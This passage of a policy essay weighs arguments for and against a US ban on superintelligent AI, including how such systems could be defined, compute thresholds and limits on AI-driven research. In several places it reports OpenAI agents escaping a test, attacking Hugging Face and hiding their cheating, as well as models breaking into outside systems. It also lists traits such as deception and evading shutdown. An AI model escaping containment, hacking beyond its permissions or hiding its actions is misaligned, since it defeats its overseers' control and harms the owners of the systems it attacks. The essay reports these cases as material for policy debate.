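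The physical controls that Ball favours would help here. Hart, a reporter at The Verge, describes an open letter in which Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman urged Congress to regulate companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Checking orders works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, and it might even stop an AI system that placed an order itself.

But the ban would do almost nothing else about loss of control, the second of the two dangers that Amodei described to the Security Council. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026, because they did not try to build a biological weapon. It would also have let OpenAI train a more capable version the next day. That gap may be acceptable to someone who agrees with Ball that the danger is low, but not to someone who agrees with Tegmark that it is high.

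## The case against any separate category

Some people accept that AI can do serious harm but would regulate it by its uses and the harm it does, without creating a new legal category. A hospital that used AI to diagnose patients would answer to health regulators, and a bank that used it to assess loans would answer to banking regulators. Nobody would need permission simply to build a more capable model.

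Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case against a separate category in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws, and that it will change society over decades. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover governments that want superintelligence for a military advantage.

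### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think a capable system threatens human control only if it also gains power, for instance if a company lets it run a payment network.

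People who fear superintelligence tend to expect that very capable AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to make sure it will use that power as people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power. Engineers already restrict other software by giving a program access only to the files it needs, monitoring what it does and building in circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. An AI system that books hospital appointments, for example, does not need to be able to delete patient records.

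In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception because fast calculation matters so much in it. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because a very persuasive system could talk someone into giving it access it should not have.

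The difficulty for this argument is that a system may take power nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI should have contained the test better. But their approach concentrates on deployment, and OpenAI's agents escaped before that stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

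### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because a new method affects many people only after researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, and other organisations reorganise their work around those products. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first of these stages.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Early figures for AI looked similar. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

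Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to learn before anyone relies on AI for more dangerous work.

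Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI system that acts on its own.

Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence about superintelligence. According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology* both predicted that AI would behave mostly like a normal tool until systems reached roughly human-level general ability. Slow adoption before then is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right about what comes afterwards.

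### Resilience instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for disasters by building resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay people to report security flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, or require companies to report serious accidents. They could also protect whistleblowers and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

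Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models. They argue that such a policy depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's parameters or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails and society has no other defences ready. Restrictions would also leave everyone relying on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

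Opponents of a separate category cite computer security as a precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, can download many of these tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan report that the tools became mainly defensive because software makers used them to fix their own products first. In the early years, though, teenagers brought down major websites.

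Some opponents of a separate category also make a political objection that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the forecast that superintelligence will escape human control. However, legislators could rarely act early against a new danger if they had to wait for such disagreement to end. The US government, for example, paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 while scientists were still arguing about the risks.

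Supporters of a separate category can agree with much of the resilience programme, since better-protected hospitals make a country safer under any AI law. The two sides disagree over a few measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models and having several competing regulators, though they acknowledge that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and change course if AI developed in ways they didn't expect. But a government can't reverse the release of an open-weight model once people have copied it, because it can't get the copies back.

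### The 2026 revision

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. For instance, AI might design new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would take years.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform present institutions. In the drug example, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They now criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat present institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. They attribute the first belief to many AI executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics.

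The clearest shift is on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said it was possible but thought AI would more likely take over AI research gradually. They did not think the speed of that research bore directly on AI's effects on society. Now Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough to want early warnings of it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapidly improving performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

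This makes Kapoor and Narayanan's position easier to test, because a run of good papers from AI agents would count against it. But a warning only helps if the government can act on it in time, and they themselves describe the US federal government as slow and obstructed. Congress could pass a law in advance that takes effect only when AI systems pass a specified test, but that law would create a separate category.

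### The tools a ban might give up

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the more direct objection that a ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI. In a statement issued the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, he said that such AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He called these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. He wants safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems, and he warned that China would carry on whatever the United States did.

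A ban could also take away defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has added language models to the software it uses to find flaws in open-source programs, and that AI could help DNA companies spot dangerous orders. If the law restricts defenders while attackers train their own models, it makes everyone less safe. A ban on superintelligence might therefore weaken defences against pandemics.

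Supporters of a ban reply that AI built as a human tool could still provide most of these benefits, as Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues. Defenders would also have to control a superintelligence before they could use it to defend anyone. This reply is convincing for a flaw-finding program that stays well below human ability in other fields, but less so if attackers in another country have a much stronger system.

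The forecast of slow adoption also weakens the argument that a ban would lose AI's benefits. If hospitals and factories need decades to make use of new AI, they have not yet got most of the value from existing models, so a pause in building better ones would give up fewer benefits in the meantime. A critic of the ban can still say that it would delay everything that comes later, but cannot easily claim both that AI's effects will arrive slowly and that a few years' delay would be ruinous.

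Castro also said that the bill rested largely on predictions about what AI might become. But OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders based his case partly on company leaders' admissions that they were losing control of their technology. Even so, an executive's description of a new product is weak evidence of what it will do.

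### Laws that already cover harmful conduct

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at Young Voices, argues that policymakers should concentrate on what AI does rather than on how intelligent it becomes. He says the United States already has the laws it needs, and the government should enforce them if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network, steals intellectual property or violates someone's privacy. He adds that Congress can fill any gaps with narrow rules.

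On 1 and 2 September 2026, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new AI-specific regulators and favour each sector's existing rules, according to Forkast. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said governments should not treat each emerging technology as a "first-of-a-kind policy problem".

Regulation by use can start before any harm occurs. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and a food truck usually needs a permit before it opens. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the regulation of self-driving cars, where officials could revoke a company's permission to operate. They did this to Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Companies needed this permission to drive on public roads, but not to develop better AI.

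Fear of lawsuits can also make companies careful. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told AI companies in September that their calls for a slowdown were not purely altruistic. He said they would face huge product-liability claims if their systems enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Sacks meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, the threat of liability is already encouraging caution.

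Under existing law, the Hugging Face attack would probably be easier to address through a lawsuit than a prosecution. US hacking law is mainly aimed at people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for carelessness, and OpenAI could easily pay because the damage was small.

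A larger attack might do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. The swarm that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. After a permanent loss of control, there would be no court to order payment, so the prospect of a lawsuit would do little to make a company careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They write that a careless company's eventual failure would be little comfort if it took civilisation down with it. They propose preventing any one company from becoming that important. This would help if the danger came from one company's AI running almost every consumer device, but not if a small developer built a system that copied itself and spread. They classify the second case as misalignment and rely on outside defences, such as better cybersecurity,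 to contain it.

Some opponents of a separate category cite steamboats as an example of successful regulation. Congress passed effective safety rules for them in 1852, after decades of fatal boiler explosions. The country survived each explosion and could apply what it had learned to the next boat. A society that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a chance to correct its mistake. This is the strongest reason to act before any harm occurs, as the law already does with biological weapons. The argument assumes that the harm is both possible and irreversible, and many opponents doubt at least one of these.

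### An agency with power over AI

In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins accepts that advanced AI could seriously threaten freedom and security, but fears what a government would do with the power to stop it. The Sanders–Casar plan would create a Cabinet-level agency to review advanced models and oversee the removal of dangerous features and the destruction of prohibited systems. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

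Officials could use such an agency to help well-connected companies or promote their own politics. This matters more for AI than for most products, because people increasingly get their information through it. Haskins would rather leave more power with the states, since a company or faction that captured one state regulator would not control the whole country. Haskins grants that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow. They would also do little about loss of control, because a system that escaped in the state with the weakest rules could spread to the others.

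Kapoor and Narayanan worry that limited controls would expand. They argue that a government that licensed new models would soon want to restrict open-weight models, and might then decide what AI research people could publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some precaution, but they set a higher bar for a measure the more it acts on expected harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law.

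Opponents of a separate category cite the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a warning. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld another made under a different law. Trump has since boasted that his administration stopped Anthropic from doing bad or "potentially bad" things, Business Standard reports.

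The danger of political abuse is real, but all of this happened without a separate category for superintelligence or an agency to run one. Officials used their existing powers over military purchasing and exports. A statute with clear standards and court review could limit such powers. It would also avoid one of the three features that Kapoor and Narayanan object to, because Congress would have passed it in the normal way.

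The risk of political abuse also depends on the form of the law. A regulator that weighs risks and benefits has many chances to favour its friends, whereas under a clear criminal ban a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the defendant built what the statute describes. Someone who fears political abuse might therefore prefer a narrow ban to a licence. The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would not avoid the problem, because it combines a ban with a powerful regulator.

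### The Trump administration's reasons

The Trump administration encourages "Super Intelligence", by which it means AI in general. But Trump has also rejected calls to slow down the most advanced systems.

Donald Trump's main reason for opposing heavy AI regulation is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times. He also wants AI to support an economy that increasingly depends on it, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). At the White House in September, he said he would never stifle a technology that would have more impact than the Industrial Revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*. His June order on AI security, printed in the Federal Register, credits the American lead partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome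 regulation". Gingrich 360's *The Golden Age of Super Intelligence* says a new bureaucracy could drive companies to develop their next systems abroad.

Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, also describes the risks as overblown.

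Trump's argument about China assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Tegmark and Scher deny that this holds for superintelligence. Altman, whose company has much to gain from winning, said that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination. The bill described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would address the worry about China in a similar way, by directing the United States to seek agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere.

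Relying on the president has a more practical weakness, which is that presidents leave office, and even a very able one can act only on what companies and officials tell him. Trump's administration asked for more than his own judgement in the September accord. Its signatories wrote, as quoted by Gingrich 360, that over time it may make sense to turn the accord's controls and audits into laws or regulations. Supporters of a separate category want Congress to do that before an accident forces it to.

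## Whether superintelligence can be defined without covering today's AI

If Congress acts before an accident, it will have to define a kind of AI that nobody has built. A loose definition would make it a crime to use the AI that people use at work today, while a strict one might not cover any system until the dangerous one was already running.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has both problems. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 and Greg Casar in the House as H.R. 10538, and both versions are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. But the Democrats won both chambers in November, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, who backs the House version, wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the new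 Congress's agenda. The sponsors may therefore soon have a chance to reword and reintroduce the bill.

Legislators can draw the line in at least five places:

| Basis of the rule | Example | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI that exceeds people across most domains | How the system compares with people |
| Precursor traits | AI that can carry out unauthorised cyberattacks | That the system can do this one thing |
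| Compute | AI trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | How much computing the developer used |
| Process | AI that designs and builds its own successor | How the company does its research |
| Purpose | Microbes held for hostile ends, under the Biological Weapons Convention | Why the person had them |

The Sanders–Casar bill combines capability, precursor traits and compute.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

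Sanders and Casar published a summary on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before they introduced the bill. The summary counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The 23 September announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

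The September summary would probably have covered some models that already existed, because a model can match people at tasks without outperforming them at any, and a broad range of tasks may be much less than half of all tasks. One of those models may be OpenAI's Astra, which the company's president suggested might count as artificial general intelligence.

It is harder to exceed people across most domains. Introducing Naam in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the blogger Noah Smith writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. If AI is superhuman in many respects but not yet in most, current models fall just outside this part of the definition. The failures that Kapoor and colleagues found in open-ended research also suggest that current models fall outside it. But a permanent ban that only narrowly excludes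 today's models might cover their successors within a year or two, including some that people could control perfectly well.

The words "across most domains" are therefore important. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) omitted them and shortened the definition to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which might include a chess program.

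The September summary also covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the human level. The later announcement does not mention modification. That makes the definition narrower, but a company could then avoid it by selling a model that falls slightly short and letting customers add the missing ability. This would be easiest with open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can retrain.

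The bill has a second definition of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one is covered. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the second as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the summary, this included "undermining" the US government, which a program that spread false election stories might arguably do. The announcement mentions only overthrowing the government. No current model has shown that it can do that, and nobody could safely test it, so a prosecutor would have to rely on experts' opinions of what the system might be able to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty avoids this difficulty with a presumption against anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission.

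### The six precursor characteristics

The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six on the bill's list. Schlangen's article, HK01 and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name these abilities:

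- to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to deceive humans
- to modify its own functions
- to evade being shut down
- to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks

A system needs only one of these capabilities to be covered. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, or deploy it, even inside the company that made it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would also forbid acquiring or distributing superintelligence itself. As with the American law on smallpox virus, a harmless purpose would be no defence against the ban on possession. A university that had downloaded an open-weight model for a literature course could be breaking the law if the model was also good at hacking.

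Current frontier models come close to the first item on the list. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Reason reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. OpenAI has put its GPT-6.2 Astra model in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, according to The Random Archivist's *2027*.

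The evidence on cyberattacks is just as direct. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that models broke into outside systems. On deception, Axios reports that the OpenAI agents involved tried to hide their cheating.

The other three are less clear. Whether a model gives "uplift" to a weapon's design depends on how much help counts, and Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. An AI agent that writes itself a new tool has in one sense modified its functions, though the numbers set by its training stay the same. A system that escapes from a test has not necessarily defied an order to stop.

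### Schlangen's objection and the best reply

Schlangen argues that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, and cites the bill's sponsors as evidence. In their announcement, they warned that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill forbids both abilities. Schlangen grants that people could argue over whether METR's figure shows that AI has "greatly" accelerated research. But the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, and it does not qualify that word.

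The sponsors could reply that they meant to cover present systems. Casar said in the announcement that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reports. Offending models would not all have to be withdrawn, because the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Tom's Guide says the department could order a company to modify a system or disconnect it from the internet. A chatbot that answers tax questions and cannot hack computer systems would remain legal.

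This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it gives up the claim that the bill is only about a future machine. It also assumes that companies can remove the forbidden abilities and keep the useful ones. They might manage this with weapons design, for example by filtering questions about viruses. Keeping a model excellent at programming while making it unable to speed up AI research seems much harder, since so much of that research is programming. Security has the same problem, because the skill of finding flaws in a hospital's software is useful both for repairing it and for breaking in.

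Lawyers for an AI company could argue that a model "automates" AI research only if it performs the whole process, and that Anthropic's staff still supervise. This might succeed, because American courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the company would still have to show that its model did not "greatly accelerate" the research, and it would be relying on a judge to narrow wording that Congress could have written better.

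The phrase "could lead to" is also ambiguous. The definition might cover a system only if a listed trait could lead to superintelligence in that system, or it might cover any system that has a listed trait. Under the second reading, it would cover a poker program, because the program deceives humans when it bluffs, and the programmer could face prison. The sponsors surely do not intend that, and one more clause could rule it out.

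### Prison for recklessness

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. HK01 reports that employees who do not make the decisions could be barred from the industry for 10 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

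A good reason to punish recklessness is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so few could be shown to have intended a particular ability. If the law required intent, an executive could ignore a warning from the company's own testers and then truthfully say that nobody had intended the model to hack.

But people can knowingly disregard a risk only if they can tell what it is. The smallpox law gives a genetic percentage. An AI executive might instead learn that a half-trained model has cut the time for a typical experiment by 30 percent, and have to decide whether that counts as greatly accelerating AI research. If a jury later thinks it does, continuing the training might be a serious crime. The executive might well stop, which the sponsors would like. The executive might also order fewer tests of the next model, because a company can more easily deny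 knowing about a forbidden ability if it has not looked for one.

A duty to test would reduce companies' temptation to stop measuring precursor characteristics. Roll Call reports that the bill would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and to get its final approval before public deployment. But those rules would take effect only after the department had written them. Until then, the ban on precursor characteristics would be of little use if companies stopped measuring them.

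### Marcus on benchmarks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), published within hours of the September announcement. He wants a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. But he called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and expected it to leave the United States behind. He also thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

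Finally, he called the proposal naive about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and said it would leave room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules".

He did not spell out how, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose a regulator divides human thinking into ten domains and finds that a model beats people in six of them, including mathematics, programming and physics. That is most domains, so the model is illegal. Now suppose the regulator decides to count mathematics, programming and physics as one domain, called technical reasoning. The model now beats people in only four domains out of eight, which is not most, so the same model is legal. An official could choose how to divide the domains in order to help one company and hurt another.

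The regulator would also have to decide which people to compare a model with. A model may be better at law than the average adult but worse than a good barrister. The sponsors' announcement refers to "human cognitive performance" without specifying whether that means the average adult's or an expert's.

Marcus was responding to the summary. The bill's later wording partly addresses the complaint about breadth, because it no longer covers AI that merely matches people. It does not address the point about benchmarks, and the ban is still permanent in that only Congress could lift it. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a colleague of Tegmark's at the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies continue with narrow tools, and with systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Before building systems of greater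 combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could control them.

That wording does not require a definition of superintelligence. It compares a proposed system with the best existing ones, which is easier than comparing it with humanity, and Marcus likes it because it would give companies a standard to work towards. However, it amounts to a demanding licence, and it deliberately covers today's AI in the sense that developers would need approval to improve on the current frontier. If the authority approved one stronger model, the frontier would move and other developers could come closer to it without approval. Legislators might prefer to fix the comparison to models that existed on a stated date.

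### Definitions that leave today's models out

Superintelligence can be defined so that no current system qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's petition defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A system that outperforms only some people would not qualify. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good similarly described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Tegmark gave CBS News a more extreme example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people put together.

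These definitions would not affect ordinary users, but they may also exclude dangerous systems. A system that could run a cyberwar and design a new virus, but wrote worse poems than the best poets, would not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Like all definitions based on capability, they are also hard to use in a ban on development, because the ban has to apply before there is a model to test.

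The campaign for a British ban puts more weight on control. Alex Sobel, who introduced the UK bill, stressed resistance to shutdown. Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI is behind that bill and the draft shown to congressional offices, counts a system as superintelligent only if no human could control it.

A statute that used Miotti's description would not cover the AI that people use today. It would also exclude a highly capable system that its makers could reliably stop, which fits the campaign's aim of keeping most AI legal. But it would be hard to prove at trial that a system met the description. The company's engineers would testify that they could control their system, and they might believe it. Waiting for a disaster to prove them wrong might make a trial impossible. The law would need some earlier sign that control was likely to fail, such as the system's ability to copy itself, but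 self-copying alone would be a poor test because simple computer worms have done it for decades.

S. 2938, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, combines several of these elements. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* paraphrases its definition of superintelligence as AI that can run by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most areas of thought, and may be able to modify itself to escape human control. S. 2938 requires all three conditions, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill joins similar ones with "or". An AI agent that works alone for two days meets part of the first condition, but S. 2938 would not cover it unless it also met the other two.

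S. 2938 can also use a vague definition because it does not make superintelligence a crime. The definition guides a testing programme that would help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human oversight, according to the text on congress.wiki. A slight error in the definition would lead officials to study the wrong model for a few months, while a similar error in the Sanders–Casar bill could send someone to prison.

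### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Legislators use training compute to define which systems a law covers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more counts as advanced AI. Work on such systems would stop at once and resume only when a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell them, Stan reports.

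A common approximation for a language model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these are for making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters.

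Take a model with 10¹¹ parameters, or 100 billion, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

This is just under the line, so the developer may continue. Now take a model with twice as many parameters and a third less text:

6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The second model is just over the limit, so its developer must stop. Yet the two models might be about equally good, because a smaller model can make up for its size by learning from more text. The second developer could get under the limit by cutting the training text from 10 trillion tokens to 8.3 trillion, and users might hardly notice the difference. The first developer would cross the limit by adding about 12 percent more text.

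Any numerical limit has borderline cases like this. A driver at 71 miles an hour is not much more dangerous than one at 69. The AI case is worse because the number measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Better data improves a model without adding operations, and so does using a larger model to help teach it. A developer can also use a design in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 10¹² parameters, a twentieth of them active, would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. That is half as many as in the first example, though the model has ten times as many parameters. None of these figures includes the computing a model uses after training, when it spends longer on a question or works with hundreds of copies of itself.

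A fixed threshold also weakens each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds annually. If that rate continues, a developer who stays just under 10²⁵ operations could, a year from now, build a model that would take 3 × 10²⁵ today. After two years the equivalent would be 9 × 10²⁵, and about a month later it would pass 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. To block the same models, Congress would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Each cut would extend the limit to smaller companies and universities.

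S. 2938 initially sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition, which applies if Congress approves it, according to Congress Docket. This keeps an unelected official from extending the law alone, but Congress would have to act faster than it usually does to keep the definition current.

The threshold certainly covers today's AI. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. But in the Sanders–Casar bill, the threshold triggers only the pause and the later approval rules, while the permanent ban depends on what a system can do. This is the better way to use such a crude measure, because if the threshold is somewhat too low, a harmless project has to wait for a review, and the reviewers can then look at the model itself.

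### Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds AI

In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a very important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes, Reason reports. The bill would regulate how companies develop AI, so Congress would not have to define superintelligence. A hospital could keep using its existing model, because the bill would apply to how developers make new ones.

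Congress would have to define recursive self-improvement instead. Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Schlangen notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Naam observes that people apply the term to anything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that builds its successors alone. A law that used the broad meaning would cover a graduate student who uses a coding assistant to write a machine-learning program.

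Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* uses the narrow meaning, describing models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A ban based on this meaning would leave most current work legal. It would also be easy to evade, since a company could employ one person to approve each of the AI's decisions without reading them.

Congress might look for something in between, such as a limit on the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's figures show that compliance would then depend heavily on how that share was measured. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company approved, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). In August AI was doing 26 percent of the company's research with high-level supervision. Under a 50 percent limit, Anthropic would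 have broken the law by the first measure but easily complied by the second.

Both figures appear in a study that Cambridge University's AI science and policy programme published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity. They recommend that governments first require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending, and when they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest limits on how far a model's abilities may advance in a given period. If legislators think they can wait a year, these reports would give them a much better idea of where to set a limit. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build its successor needs less measurement, because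 a regulator only has to check dates.

A rule based on purpose could ban attempts to build superintelligence, much as the general-purpose criterion bans holding microbes for hostile purposes. It would not affect people who use AI to translate letters. But a company could stop calling its goal superintelligence and continue the same research, and the rule would not cover a developer who built superintelligence by accident.

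### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

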